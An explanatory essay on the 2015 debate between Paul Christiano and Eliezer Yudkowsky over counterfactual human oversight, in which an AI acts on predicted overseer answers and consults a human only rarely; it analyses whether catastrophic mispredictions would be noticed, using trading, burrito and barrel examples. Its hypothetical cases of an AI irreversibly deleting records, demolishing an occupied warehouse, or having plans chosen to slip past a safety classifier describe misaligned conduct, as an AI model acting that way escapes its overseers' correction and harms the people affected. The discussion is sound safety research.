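# Whether a machine's wrong predictions of human behaviour would be noticed

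## Acting on a person's predicted answers

An AI system that works for a person often needs that person's judgement on whether to go ahead, which of two options to take, or whether some side effect matters. It can stop and ask, or it can estimate what the person would say and act on that, as an experienced assistant usually does. Estimating saves the person a great deal of time, but if the estimate is wrong, the system acts on an instruction the person would not have given. In December 2015 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI safety, argued over how dangerous this is, and in particular over whether an error bad enough to cause a catastrophe would also be bad enough for someone to notice.

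The overseer is the person whose instructions or objections the system follows or predicts. The predictor is a learned model that assigns probabilities to what the overseer would say or do in a given situation. A misprediction is a prediction that differs from what the overseer would have said or done.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

Discussions of machine autonomy usually distinguish systems that run without supervision, systems that do what a human tells them (human in the loop), and systems that a human watches and can override (human on the loop). Christiano added another arrangement in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post from his blog on AI control that the website Arbital carried. Each time the system is about to act, it consults a human with a very small probability, and it does what it predicts the human would say if consulted. The loop is "counterfactual" because the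 system usually acts without asking the human.

Christiano's reasons are mostly about time. Human attention is limited, and a person's answer can arrive minutes or hours after a machine needs it. If people answer only a tiny share of the questions, one person can cover many machines at once and none of the machines has to wait. A less obvious benefit is that an overseer who faces a handful of questions a day can read the background and think for an hour about each, so the predictor predicts a careful answer instead of a snap one. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, quotes his remark that a good evaluation of a decision the machine made in one second could take several hours. Since the answer needn't arrive before the machine acts, it could even come from a group of people or, in Christiano's extreme example, a whole democracy.

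Designers also can't simply write the overseer's wishes down as rules. One of Christiano's examples is a system that trades assets. The rule "Buy whatever should cost more tomorrow" doesn't cover cases where the asset turns out to be frozen, or where the purchase causes legal trouble or some harm that the rule's author never thought of. A person would object in such cases even without having foreseen them, and a decent predictor of that person should forecast the objection.

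Suppose the trading system has picked a block of shares to buy, and its design calls for the overseer's approval. The system flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001% (Christiano's figure), or once in 100,000 flips. It sends the overseer the relevant context and requests a verdict only if the coin lands heads, and she may reply long after the trade. Either way, the predictor forecasts the verdict she would eventually give if the coin landed heads. The system treats this forecast as her verdict and buys if the forecast is "go ahead".

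The system bases the purchase on the forecast even when the coin lands heads. The overseer's real answer may come too late to stop that trade, but it shows how good the forecast was. As long as the predictor cannot tell how the coin will fall, the counterfactual question "what would she say if the system asked?" amounts to "given heads, what does she say?" This is an ordinary conditional forecast, which can be checked each time the coin lands heads.

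At this rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day would call its overseer about ten times. If each answer takes her an hour, that is about ten hours of work, compared with a million hours if she had to answer everything.

### What the rare consultations are for

Christiano gave two reasons for keeping the probability above zero. One is that an overseer whom the system very rarely consults may forget how to do the job. Preventing this requires very few reviews per machine, because a person who reviews a few decisions a day across thousands of machines stays in practice.

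The other reason to consult people is to collect training data. Each consultation pairs a situation with a person's real answer, and the predictor learns from these pairs. How many it needs depends on how much it can infer from the evidence it already has. A capable system with a record of someone saying "Please be careful with those boxes" can infer an objection to any plan that involves dropping them, without examples of reactions to dropped boxes. A weak system may need to consult people regularly, though many similar systems can share the answers.

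In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano related the coin to ordinary supervised learning, in which developers fit a model to examples that people have labelled with the right answers. Such models can fail because the cases they handle in use differ from those in training, either because the world has changed or because the training examples contained an accidental pattern. The coin removes this difference by selecting cases for labelling at random, and only after the system has made its decision, so nothing that the learner can detect separates the labelled cases from the rest. Christiano concluded that a learner that behaves well on the labelled cases must behave well on the others.

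That holds for averages but is much weaker for rare cases. If the person is consulted on one decision in 100,000, a kind of situation that turns up once in ten million decisions gets a label about once in a trillion decisions. Until then, good results on other situations are poor evidence about this one.

How well the arrangement works depends on the predictor. Christiano thought that with a very good one, the predicted overseer may do better than the real one, having had longer to think. The system will make errors if the predictor is poor, including ones that a human who was present would have caught, although it still aims at that human's preferences. He also proposed recording the context of a decision, letting people deliberate over it at length, and testing whether the machine or a human in a hurry better predicts their conclusion. He thought even a weak predictor might do better than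 the hurried human on decisions that people make quickly or under emotional pressure.

He granted in the same Arbital post that the predictor is a new point of failure. He called it a minor addition because involving the human already introduces many others, such as the communication channel, the human's understanding of the situation, and the code that handles the reply. Much of the dispute with Yudkowsky is about how minor the addition is.

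### Genies and pseudo-genies

The 2015 exchange used terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguishes "genies" from "sovereigns" among types of advanced AI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a genie as an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with broad abilities like a human's) that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to be completed with a bounded amount of effort. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives "Paint all cars pink" as a sample order. A sovereign pursues long-term goals on its own. Genies are attractive for safety partly because they can ask their users questions before and during a task, provided they recognise when a situation is ambiguous.

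An act-based agent acts on its user's short-term preferences about what to do next. Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the name, described three versions in another post on Arbital, in which the agent takes the action the user would most approve of, would tell it to take, or would prefer it to take. All three require a prediction, because the agent works out what the user would answer if asked, whereas a genie asks for its orders.

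Christiano argued that a designer can mechanically turn any genie into something very close to an act-based agent. The designer starts with a genie that behaves safely with its human involved, and finds every point at which it would consult the human or give the human an opportunity to intervene. At each of those points the designer adds the coin and the predictor, so that the system consults the human with small probability, predicts the response, and carries on as if the predicted response had arrived. The result is called a pseudo-genie. The rest of the design is unchanged, so any difference in behaviour comes from replacing answers with predictions.

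Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the pseudo-genie only "so long as nothing goes wrong", and one of his concerns was memory. A real genie's user remembers the last 99 questions. When a pseudo-genie consults its user, that person has seen none of them, because the predictor answered them all, and may respond differently. Christiano had already remarked that a pseudo-genie's user would need to behave slightly differently. A designer therefore has to decide whether the predictor should forecast an overseer who has followed the whole job or one who has only been given a summary.

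The conversion matters because the need for real human involvement grows quickly. In the Arbital thread, Christiano argued that a genie needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision, and that the human may need help from other AI systems, each of which needs humans for its own decisions. If every decision drew on ten others, people would have to give ten answers one level down, a hundred at the next and a thousand at the one after that. He expected the burden to grow exponentially in this way, which no fixed increase in staff could cover, and thought it would put genies at a hopeless disadvantage.

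### Probabilities, single guesses and calibration

A predictor produces probabilities, but a pseudo-genie has to act on an answer. It can use the modal prediction, which is the single most probable answer, or a sampled prediction, which is drawn at random according to the probabilities, so that an answer with a 2% probability comes up 2% of the time. A predictor is calibrated when things it gives probability *p* happen in a fraction *p* of cases.

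Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor gives a 90% probability to "approve", 8% to "approve with changes" and 2% to "refuse" for a certain kind of purchase, and the system handles 1,000 such purchases.

| Verdict | Probability | Modal predictions | Sampled predictions (on average) | What the overseer would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Approve with changes | 8% | 0 | 80 | 80 |
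| Refuse | 2% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A system that acts on the modal prediction is wrong 100 times. It never predicts a refusal, so it buys all 20 of the things that the overseer would have refused. Sampling produces about the right number of refusals but places them at random among the thousand purchases. On average, fewer than one of them lands on a purchase that she would have refused, and the rate of agreement falls from 90% to about 82% (0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02²).

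The predictor is still calibrated, but it can't distinguish the 20 purchases from the others. A sharper predictor, with access to whatever bothers the overseer about those 20, could give "refuse" a high probability for them and almost none for the rest, and it would be calibrated too. Calibration alone is therefore little evidence that a predictor will get the case that matters right.

### Wrong, noticed, harmful

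A wrong prediction does not always get noticed or cause serious harm, and the harm can be serious even when nobody notices the error. If the trading system buys at ten o'clock and the overseer would have said eleven, the prediction is wrong, but nobody will ever know and little follows. If it buys a warehouse of onions for a fund that holds only shares, everyone notices, and the onions are resold at a loss. If it buys bonds from a company that the overseer knows, from a conversation last week, to be a front for smugglers, the trade looks like any other on the books and the harm may be serious. A correct prediction can also do harm, since the overseer might have approved a ruinous trade herself.

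The overseer may notice a wrong prediction if the case is randomly selected for her to check, or when she sees the consequences. An outsider may find it in the logs. The system may also flag the case before acting if the predictor's uncertainty is high, which is far more useful than finding the error after the money is gone.

Christiano separated these questions more carefully than a quick reading of the exchange suggests. He thought that the failures caused by prediction errors would mostly not be malignant, but he never claimed that predictors would make no errors. In a comment on his Arbital post about act-based agents, he addressed the worry that a predictor might model people as pursuing a slightly wrong goal and so predict that they would approve of something fatal. He replied that such a prediction would clearly be bad, so the dispute was about how hard it would be to recognise it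 as bad, or at least doubtful. Yudkowsky contested the claim that, if the human behaves sensibly, a catastrophe that the real genie would have avoided requires a prediction that seems "obviously and badly wrong", and this claim combines all three questions.

### The two positions in 2015

Christiano was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that funds work on AI safety, supported his research with a grant. Kumar gives the recommended amount as $50,000 and the project's title as "Counterfactual Human Oversight". According to the project summary, such systems are safe only if they do not cause harm by incorrectly predicting their human operator. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wanted a theoretical understanding of advanced AI before anyone built it. The *MIRI Technical Research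 Agenda* describes a search for agent designs that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned.

Christiano wanted to turn as many safety problems as possible into learning problems. If a plan has huge side effects, a human should reject it, and the agent should learn from the rejection to avoid them. In an undated exchange on Arbital, he wrote that it was an empirical question which of these lessons would be hard to learn, and that hand-coded solutions did not have an encouraging record against learned ones. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come too late. A small model could seem to learn a concept perfectly because its test contained the same problems as its training, and the part of the assumption on which everyone's survival depended would remain untested until the system was already powerful.

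They also disagreed about how much a genie needs to predict. Yudkowsky hoped for one that keeps its side effects small and reports the large effects it expects, so that people can check them. He argued in the Arbital thread that such a genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what humans would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano doubted that a machine could carry out instructions safely without predicting its user about as well as a pseudo-genie must. If he was right, the genie's reliance on real answers adds little safety, because a genie that predicts badly would be unsafe too.

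Yudkowsky offered an explanation, which he said might be unfair, for his wider disagreement with Christiano. He saw building a safe superhuman machine as like building a space shuttle, which a single O-ring at the wrong temperature can destroy. He thought Christiano did not share his feeling that small structural faults add up to death.

Language models made the question practical. Developers first train them to predict text that people wrote, and a model that can continue a record of someone's remarks is already a rough predictor of that person. Christiano later worked on such models at OpenAI, where, according to Filan (2021), he eventually ran the language model alignment team.

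## The claim that a catastrophic misprediction would be obvious

Late in the exchange, Christiano reduced his case to two claims about the pseudo-genie so that Yudkowsky could identify the one he rejected. The weak claim is that a pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it mispredicts its overseer or the real genie would have failed catastrophically too. Christiano thought this was obvious. If the genie and the pseudo-genie do the same job, they take the same steps until the genie asks its overseer a question. If she would say "no" and the predictor also forecasts "no", they go on taking the same steps. Their steps can diverge only at a question where the forecast differs from her answer. So if the genie finishes safely and the pseudo-genie ends in disaster, the predictor got at least one answer wrong.

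This is not much comfort by itself, because even the best possible predictor will sometimes be wrong, as Christiano granted in the Arbital thread. He hoped that very powerful systems would predict accurately in the situations that actually come up. His strong claim, which depends less on that hope, is that if the overseer behaves sensibly, a catastrophe requires a prediction that "seems obviously and badly wrong", unless the real genie would have failed too.

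Christiano did not break the argument into steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The pseudo-genie behaves as the genie would, except where a predicted answer differs from the one the overseer would have given the genie.
2. The genie would have done the job without a catastrophe.
3. The overseer is sensible. She does not give or approve orders that she can see would end in catastrophe, and she objects if she sees one coming.
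4. A misprediction can turn a safe job into a catastrophe only if the predictor forecasts that she would order, approve or let pass something that she would in fact strongly oppose.
5. A forecast of that kind about a sensible person seems obviously and badly wrong.

Conclusion: if the pseudo-genie causes a catastrophe, at least one of its predictions was obviously and badly wrong.

The conclusion describes the kind of error that a catastrophe requires, but not how often a predictor makes such errors, and the pseudo-genie is safe only if they almost never happen. An obvious error may also go unnoticed, since the system acts on nearly all of its predictions without a person reading them. Christiano cares whether an error is obvious mainly because obvious errors should be easy to avoid. If anybody could see that a prediction is absurd, even a modest predictor should not make it. Most of the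 support he offered was meant to show that such errors are avoidable.

### Why a weak predictor might be enough

Christiano's main example is an order that kills the person who gives it. He fully expected that a pseudo-genie working for him would not predict that he would give an instruction that foreseeably led to his death, except in exceptional circumstances or if he had agreed to die. A predictor that knows a plan will kill the user can work out that the user won't order it. It can do this without knowing much else about him, such as his views on art or justice, and without a careful definition of death.

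The word "foreseeably" matters here. If the system does not know that a plan is fatal, it may well predict that the overseer would order it. But a real genie with the same knowledge would not have warned her either, and it would also have failed if she had given the order. The strong claim survives that case, but it has more trouble when the overseer knows something that the system does not. Suppose a genie asks whether to demolish a seemingly empty warehouse, and the overseer replies that people have been sleeping there. The genie learns this from her answer, but the pseudo-genie only predicts her answer without knowing about the people, so it forecasts a "yes" and demolishes the warehouse. She would call that forecast insane, although anyone with the system's evidence might have made it. Yudkowsky's main objection to the word "obviously" is of this type, and he illustrated it with barrels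 that a person can look into but the machine can't.

Christiano also asked whether losing control of one's machines, or accidentally creating a hostile superintelligence, was so much subtler than dying that a predictor would be more likely to miss it. He thought directly killing the user was the more likely failure. But loss of control seems subtler in one respect, because people can recognise a fatal order by its result, whereas they tend to hand over control through orders that sensible people give all the time, such as letting a program place larger trades without confirmation. A forecast that the overseer would approve the larger trades isn't obviously wrong, and may even be right.

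When Christiano asked whether a pseudo-genie would really predict instructions that led to his death, Yudkowsky answered "Yes!" He said in the Arbital thread that he was not convinced every fatal outcome with later, more capable genies would involve a prediction error, because a powerful search might find a plan that Christiano would approve by mistake. The strong claim covers such a plan only if the real genie would have found it too.

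Christiano thought the errors that could make a pseudo-genie dangerous are totally unlike the ones a sophisticated person makes about somebody else. A friend may be wrong about whether you would sell your house, but won't think you want it burnt down with you inside. He thought his argument required far less skill than people often show when they guess which jokes will offend someone they know well, or which job offer that person will take. Yudkowsky agreed that the errors differ in kind for early genies, where his worry was also about cruder errors.

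That agreement helps Christiano less than it might seem. If early genies make errors that no person would make, people will find those errors obvious, but that doesn't mean the machine will avoid them. A machine can predict many other things well and still lack something that every adult knows.

### Accidents and alien goals

Christiano doubted that ordinary mispredictions lead to the kind of failure that worried both him and Yudkowsky, which he called "intelligent optimization of alien goals". He meant a capable machine that works cleverly towards something nobody wants.

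A pseudo-genie that is mistaken about one of its overseer's wishes still aims at what she wants. If it wrongly predicts that she would like the office painted green, it paints the office green. At her next opportunity to intervene, it predicts her reaction to the green walls and repaints them. Christiano put such failures in the same category as any other mistake in carrying out a task, regrettable but temporary. He argued that a misunderstanding about the details need not end in catastrophe as long as the designers correctly define human values as whatever humans want.

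The later forecasts come from the same predictor, so they can repeat its mistake. Suppose it has wrongly learned that the overseer wants old records deleted. It forecasts that she will order the deletion, and because of the same mistaken belief, it also forecasts that she won't object. A real genie's overseer would object as soon as the genie asked. Once the records are deleted, they can't be restored.

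So a misprediction can do great and permanent damage without any alien goal. Christiano's argument is much better as a reason to expect the damage to be accidental. A system that still aims at what its overseer wants has no motive to hide the error or resist intervention, so a person who finds out in time can stop the accident more easily.

### Catching objections at 1%

A system that acts on the most probable answer will never predict an objection to which it assigns a 2% probability. To address this, Christiano proposed training a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) to identify instructions to which the human would object vigorously with 1% probability. He thought it would catch most of the instructions to which the human would actually object.

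If the classifier is calibrated, the arithmetic supports him. The figures below are made up and assume about a million instructions, of which 1,000 would draw a vigorous objection.

| Predicted probability of a vigorous objection | Instructions | Real objections among them | Caught with the bar at 50% | Caught with the bar at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 10,000 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
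| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 1,011,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 900 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 1% lets the classifier catch 900 objections instead of 600. But it also flags 11,000 instructions instead of 1,000, and about eleven in twelve of those flags are false alarms. The system could refer the flagged instructions to the real overseer or drop them. Either way it loses time or usefulness on roughly 1% of its instructions, which is a small loss if the alternative is a catastrophe.

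The other 100 objections are scattered among a million instructions that the classifier rates as safe. Christiano only said "most", so they don't refute him. The important question is whether any of these 100 are objections to catastrophic instructions. If catastrophic instructions are like the order that kills the person who gave it, they should be the easiest to flag.

The value of the low bar also depends on how the classifier handles instructions unlike any it has seen. If they make it uncertain, the bar helps a lot, because a slight doubt is enough for a flag. The bar makes no difference if the classifier is confidently wrong about them. Christiano added the condition that nothing in the system should be choosing plans for their ability to get past the classifier. He thought a designer should never let that happen.

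### An overseer who missed the earlier questions

The argument so far assumes that the predictions are the only difference between the pseudo-genie and the genie. Yudkowsky (2015) challenged this assumption by pointing to the 99 earlier questions, which the pseudo-genie's overseer never saw.

A user who has turned down three strange requests in one morning will be suspicious of the fourth. With a pseudo-genie, the predictor turns down the first three on her behalf. If the coin then lands heads and the system calls her about the fourth, it is the only strange request she has seen that day, and she may let it through. Her answer also becomes training data, so after many such calls the predictor will be good at predicting an overseer who has no reason to be suspicious.

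This is a problem for the weak claim, because the pseudo-genie could now fail where the genie would have been safe, even though the predictor correctly forecasts what the overseer would say if called. Christiano could reply that a forecast is accurate only if it matches what she would have said after living through the whole job, as step 1 above puts it. That makes the weak claim true again, but the consultations no longer test whether forecasts are accurate in this sense, because they compare them with the answers of an overseer who hasn't followed the job. In most jobs no overseer follows everything, so there is no answer of the right kind to compare the forecast with.

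Designers can narrow this gap. The system could send the overseer the record of earlier questions and predicted answers with the new question, and give her an hour to read it, which fits Christiano's idea of a few careful reviews a day. She could also occasionally sit through an entire job, as a real genie's user would, though this would take her just as long. Yudkowsky did not think the problem fatal. He set a similar condition for the questions, which must not change in the conversion or give the system new ways to choose them for the reaction they will get.

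### Coverage at the critical junctures

Yudkowsky's larger doubt was about how good the predictor would be. Its coverage, the range of situations in which it is accurate, can have serious gaps even when its average accuracy is excellent. A predictor that is right 99.9% of the time still mispredicts 10,000 out of ten million decisions. If everything depends on twenty of those ten million, the predictor could get all twenty wrong and still be right 99.9% of the time.

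Yudkowsky was discussing "Do What I Mean" genies, which try to carry out what a user intended by an order. He did not expect many of the ones worth building to be capable of "knowably reliably accurate predictions" at all the most critical junctures, and he thought most projects to turn such genies into pseudo-genies would fail for this reason. The word "knowably" matters because designers need good grounds to believe that the predictor will be accurate at those junctures before they stop asking the overseer, and a predictor that happens to be accurate does not give them those grounds.

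Some designers might even want poor coverage. Arbital's article on the behaviorist genie describes a proposed system that would model minds, including its programmers' minds, only in very limited ways, though it might understand the material world well enough to invent nanotechnology. The article calls this a very severe restriction because it blocks several obvious ways of getting the system to identify what people value, even for plain commands. Turning a behaviorist genie into a pseudo-genie would require restoring the fuller modelling of minds that its designers left out.

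Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano had taken too much inspiration from that decade's algorithms and saw every prediction about people as the same supervised learning problem. He warned that this was probably a caricature. Christiano rejected this view as obviously crazy. He replied that machines could already make some predictions about people and would not be able to make others until humans were obsolete.

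His better answer is that the strong claim only requires the predictor to avoid absurd answers at critical junctures, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the right answer at each one. A predictor might have no idea which of two trade treaties a president would sign and still be certain that she would not sign away the country. If most critical junctures have one option that any sensible person would refuse, partial coverage may be enough. It won't be enough if several options look acceptable and one of them would be disastrous. Neither man offered any measurements, so each relied on his own idea of what critical junctures are like.

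They also disagreed about the role of real people. Christiano suggested in the Arbital thread that a strictly superhuman AI would not need human involvement. In his view, people help early systems because they are better than the machines at some things, especially reasoning about other people, so the gaps in coverage close as the machines improve.

Yudkowsky gave a second reason to keep asking. A machine may be superhumanly good at answering well-specified questions and yet start with worse values, or with a way of making decisions that a blackmailer can exploit, and more thinking would not lead it to change them. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for a property on which two AIs can differ and each would want to stay as it is. Christiano conceded that predicting people does not entirely escape this problem, because the predictions still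 depend on a prior, the probabilities that a predictor starts with before it sees any evidence.

### Making a burrito

Christiano remarked that the genie's only advantage seemed to be that it makes no prediction errors about humans. Yudkowsky replied, "Well, YES." He considered this a large advantage and meant the burrito example to show why.

Suppose someone asks a cautious genie for a burrito. The genie has learned a deliberately narrow boundary from examples of burritos, so whatever it makes will closely resemble them. It also keeps its side effects small, and if it expects a large one, it tells the user and waits. It can do all this without predicting what people would think of burrito-making machines. Yudkowsky thought this kind of caution was plausibly far easier to achieve than full and correct predictions of human judgement, though still not easy. A naive version would go badly wrong,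 because the system might rearrange the whole universe to minimise its measured "impact".

Yudkowsky was comparing two instructions, the first roughly "avoid needless effects, and tell me about the big ones" and the second "predict what I would consider harm, so well that I need not check". A system can follow the first clumsily and remain safe, since its mistakes are mostly unnecessary caution and unnecessary questions. He gave better than even odds that a system fit for the second would be a lot harder to build, and that it would be a lot harder to know one had built it. He also allowed that nearly all of the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case the extra step might add only 1% to the difficulty.

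Christiano's doubt that a genie can do without predicting its user applies to the first instruction too. In his own approach, described in another exchange on Arbital, the system treats the instruction "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. That judgement takes into account how well a step gets cars painted and how large its side effects are.

The kitchen example gives his view some support. Making a burrito uses up the last tortillas, costs a few dollars, heats the room and leaves a smell in the curtains. Somebody has to decide which of these effects are needless and which are large enough to report. A purely physical measure might rank the heat above the loss of the tortillas, but someone who was saving them for dinner would disagree. A genie that reports everything is safe but useless, and to report the right things it needs some idea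 of what its user cares about.

Even so, "some idea" may be much less than the pseudo-genie requires. Once a designer converts the burrito genie, it still prepares its report of large side effects, but it nearly always sends the report to the predictor instead of the user. A forecast therefore replaces the check that made the cautious genie safe, even though the genie was attractive because nobody had to trust its forecasts of human opinion. The forecast may be good enough for deciding whether to use the last tortillas, but it is much less likely to be good enough when the report concerns an effect on society that nobody has considered before, which is when the report matters most.

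A designer could reduce the effect of the conversion by always sending the largest reports to a person. Christiano's objection would then be that demand for human answers grows exponentially, so even a rule that covers only large effects might eventually require more people than exist.

### What the two agreed on

Yudkowsky suspected for a while that Christiano was assuming away the entire problem of building a safe AI in a single step. Christiano said he was claiming only that someone with an AI that works well with human involvement could make one that works well with very little of it, provided it predicts people well enough. He called this one of about ten steps in his research programme. It mattered to him because it would give anyone who could build a safe genie a fairly clear way to remove most of the human labour.

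Yudkowsky mostly agreed, as long as "good enough" means that the predictions are actually accurate and not just reasonable given the data. He was willing to call prediction in this sense a well-specified problem. He thought that if a genie could predict its orders reliably and with full coverage, and its designers could know this, they could probably convert it with much less effort and insight than it took to build, even allowing for the overseer's missing memories. He could imagine someone achieving total coverage by examining a programmer's brain at the molecular level. That would involve some mindcrime, his word for wrongs done to minds inside a computer. Such wrongs could occur if a model of a person were detailed enough to be a person itself. He accepted the weak claim provided that mindcrime does not count as a catastrophe.

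He judged that they were "mostly on the same page" about the weak claim, and that they differed mainly over how well the AIs people ought to build would predict human behaviour. He did not accept the strong claim as it stood. Besides his objection to "obviously", he worried that many small divergences, none of them a glaring error, could add up to a catastrophe.

Christiano agreed that they gave different odds of disaster, and attributed this to different views of humanity's competence, how fast AI would improve and the nature of the safety problem. He thought their disagreements about which problems to work on came more from different approaches to research than from different degrees of optimism.

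## Errors obvious to a person but reasonable for a machine

Yudkowsky bases his objection to the word "obviously" on a thought experiment. A person can look into ten barrels, but an AI cannot, and the AI has to predict what the person will say about each one. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth too, but it holds white balls, and the person shouts, "No, you fool! Red is nothing like white!"

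To the person this is a huge error, but the AI had nine "reds" to go on, and most people in its position would have guessed the same. Yudkowsky therefore insisted that "obviously and badly wrong" has to mean obvious to the person, even if the mistake was reasonable given the earlier answers. The strong claim still holds on this reading, since the prediction did look absurd to somebody, but it is much less reassuring. Christiano expected even a modest predictor to avoid absurd predictions, and the AI makes one here because it cannot see inside the barrel.

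### Wrong, unreasonable and absurd

The story mixes three standards for a bad prediction. A prediction is wrong if it differs from the person's real answer. It is unreasonable if the predictor's own evidence pointed to a different answer, and absurd if it looks ridiculous to a person who can see the situation. Changing the tenth barrel or the guess produces cases where a prediction is bad by one standard but not by another.

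| Tenth barrel | Prediction | Wrong? | Unreasonable after nine reds? | Absurd to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White balls | "Red" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reddish balls that she calls "orange" | "Red" | Yes | No | No |
| Red balls | "White" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White balls | "White" | No | Yes | No |

The prediction in the last row is a lucky guess. It would pass any comparison with the person's answers, although a predictor that guesses this way will do badly on other barrels. An auditor has to know what evidence the predictor had to find unreasonable predictions, and someone has to look into the barrel to find absurd ones.

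Christiano's argument works only if absurd predictions are also unreasonable given what the predictor knows, because a competent predictor won't make unreasonable ones. This holds in his example of the fatal order, where the predictor knows that the plan will kill the user. It fails in the barrels example, where only the person knows the fact that makes the prediction absurd.

### How surprised the AI should be

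Suppose the AI starts with only the information that some share *s* of all barrels hold red balls, and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). For a given share, the probability of nine reds in a row is *s*⁹, and the average of *s*⁹ over all shares is 1/10. The average for ten reds in a row is 1/11. The probability that the tenth barrel is red, given nine reds, is therefore 1/11 divided by 1/10, which is 10/11, or about 91%. The probability that it is not red is 1/11.

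Statisticians measure surprise as the natural logarithm of one over the probability, in units called nats. When the person says "white", the AI's surprise is ln 11, or about 2.4 nats. Getting three or four heads in a row from a coin is about as surprising. Someone looking at white balls might give a one-in-a-million chance that she will say "red", to allow for a slip of the tongue. If she did say it, her surprise would be about 13.8 nats.

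More evidence of the same kind makes the AI more confident. If all *n* barrels so far were red, the uniform prior gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next one is not, which is one in a thousand after 998 barrels. A predictor that had seen ten million routine approvals and no objections would put the chance of an objection at about one in ten million if nothing set the next case apart. This confidence is justified if the next barrel comes from the same stock, but badly misplaced if somebody filled it differently.

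The prediction also depends on the prior. Suppose a second AI begins with a 50% probability that all barrels hold the same colour, with red and white equally likely, and otherwise reasons like the first. After nine reds, it gives a tenth red a probability of 65/66, or about 98.5%. A third AI that treats each barrel as a separate coin toss still gives 50%. All three received the same nine answers, and none made an arithmetic mistake.

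### What the barrels stand for

In Yudkowsky's analogy, the contents of the barrels stand for reflectively consistent degrees of freedom that are "not fully correlated", so knowing a person's position on nine of them isn't enough to infer the tenth.

Yudkowsky's standard illustration of such a degree of freedom is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees that he would kill people afterwards, and he doesn't want that. By the same reasoning, a machine that wants only paperclips would reject any change that made it want something else. Neither would find an error in its own values by thinking harder. Yudkowsky contrasts this with faults such as misunderstanding general relativity, losing to humans at poker, or crashing when shown a picture of a dolphin. A machine that keeps improving itself would probably fix those without anyone directing it to.

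Ways of making decisions can be stable like this too, and Yudkowsky's examples include giving in to blackmail and falling for Pascal's Mugging. In the version on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim hands over five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to justify paying. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky attributed the problem to common formal versions of Occam's razor, which give more probability to hypotheses with short descriptions. The size of a threat can grow much faster than the length of its description. The expression 3^^3, in a notation for repeated powers, stands for 7,625,597,484,987, and adding one more arrow gives a number far larger than any physical quantity. Most people refuse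 to pay, but a machine whose prior leads it to pay would not regard that prior as a fault.

The predictor only has to forecast what the overseer will say, though, not share her values. What she will say is a question of fact, so predictors with very different values could give the same forecast. This is why Christiano said that such predictions "almost but not quite" avoid reflectively consistent degrees of freedom, the exception being that they depend on a prior. The overseer's past answers outweigh the prior on familiar questions, but when they leave a question open, the forecast depends largely on the prior, as it did for the three AIs.

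Christiano gave an extreme example. A predictor might assign a high probability to being inside a simulation in which a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human. It would then predict bizarre orders, which would look absurd to everyone else but follow from its assumptions. Christiano set this problem aside for the sake of his argument.

Suppose an overseer has approved the deletion of nine unused programs, and the tenth is a simulation of a human brain, detailed enough that she would think of it as somebody. Her nine approvals contain no information about whether she cares about simulated people, so even a cleverer system couldn't learn this from them. If the system predicts that she will approve the tenth deletion too, she will be horrified. Yudkowsky argued for keeping humans in the loop precisely because a person may object to things that even a good modeller could not know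 she would object to.

### Asking about the tenth barrel

A calibrated AI that gives 10/11 to "red" still gives 1/11 to "not red", and it can ask before it acts. Suppose a wrong guess has probability *p* and does harm *H*, and asking a question does harm *c*. Asking is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. With *p* at 1/11, the AI should ask whenever a wrong guess would do more than eleven times as much harm as a question. If a wrong guess would be catastrophic, the AI should ask at far lower probabilities. This is the reasoning behind Christiano's proposal to flag instructions with a 1% chance of a vigorous objection.

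This is a good answer to the story as Yudkowsky told it. The guess "red" was reasonable, but it would have been unreasonable to rely on it for anything important without asking a question first.

The rule works less well if the AI has no record of the feature that matters. Suppose one barrel in a thousand holds white balls, and the AI's records list only each barrel's weight and position, which are unrelated to colour. A perfectly calibrated AI then gives "white" a probability of 0.1% for every barrel, so under the rule it must ask about all of them or none. Asking about all of them saves no labour, and asking about none means it gets every white barrel wrong. The brain simulation poses the same problem if the system's records show only a program's size and when someone last used it.

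Estimating the harm *H* also requires predicting the overseer, because *H* depends on what she would mind. A system that doesn't know she cares about simulated people will estimate the harm of deleting an unused program at roughly zero. It then won't ask her first, even if it thinks there is a 1/11 chance she would say "no", because it expects any objection to be trivial.

The AI may also fail to realise that a case is new. The figure of 1/11 assumes that the tenth barrel comes from the same stock as the other nine. If a different supplier filled it, the nine answers are weak evidence, and the AI's probability should move back towards where it was before those answers. But the AI has to notice the change of supplier first, and good calibration on the old stock, however carefully measured, doesn't show that it will.

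### Indirect evidence from human writing

The AI in the story has only nine one-word answers, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, some of which may bear on the tenth barrel. Even one good clue can be enough to reverse the prediction. After nine reds, the odds are ten to one in favour of red. Suppose the tenth barrel carries a stamp, and the AI has learned from its training that this stamp is twenty times as likely on a barrel of white balls as on a barrel of red ones. The odds are now two to one in favour of white.

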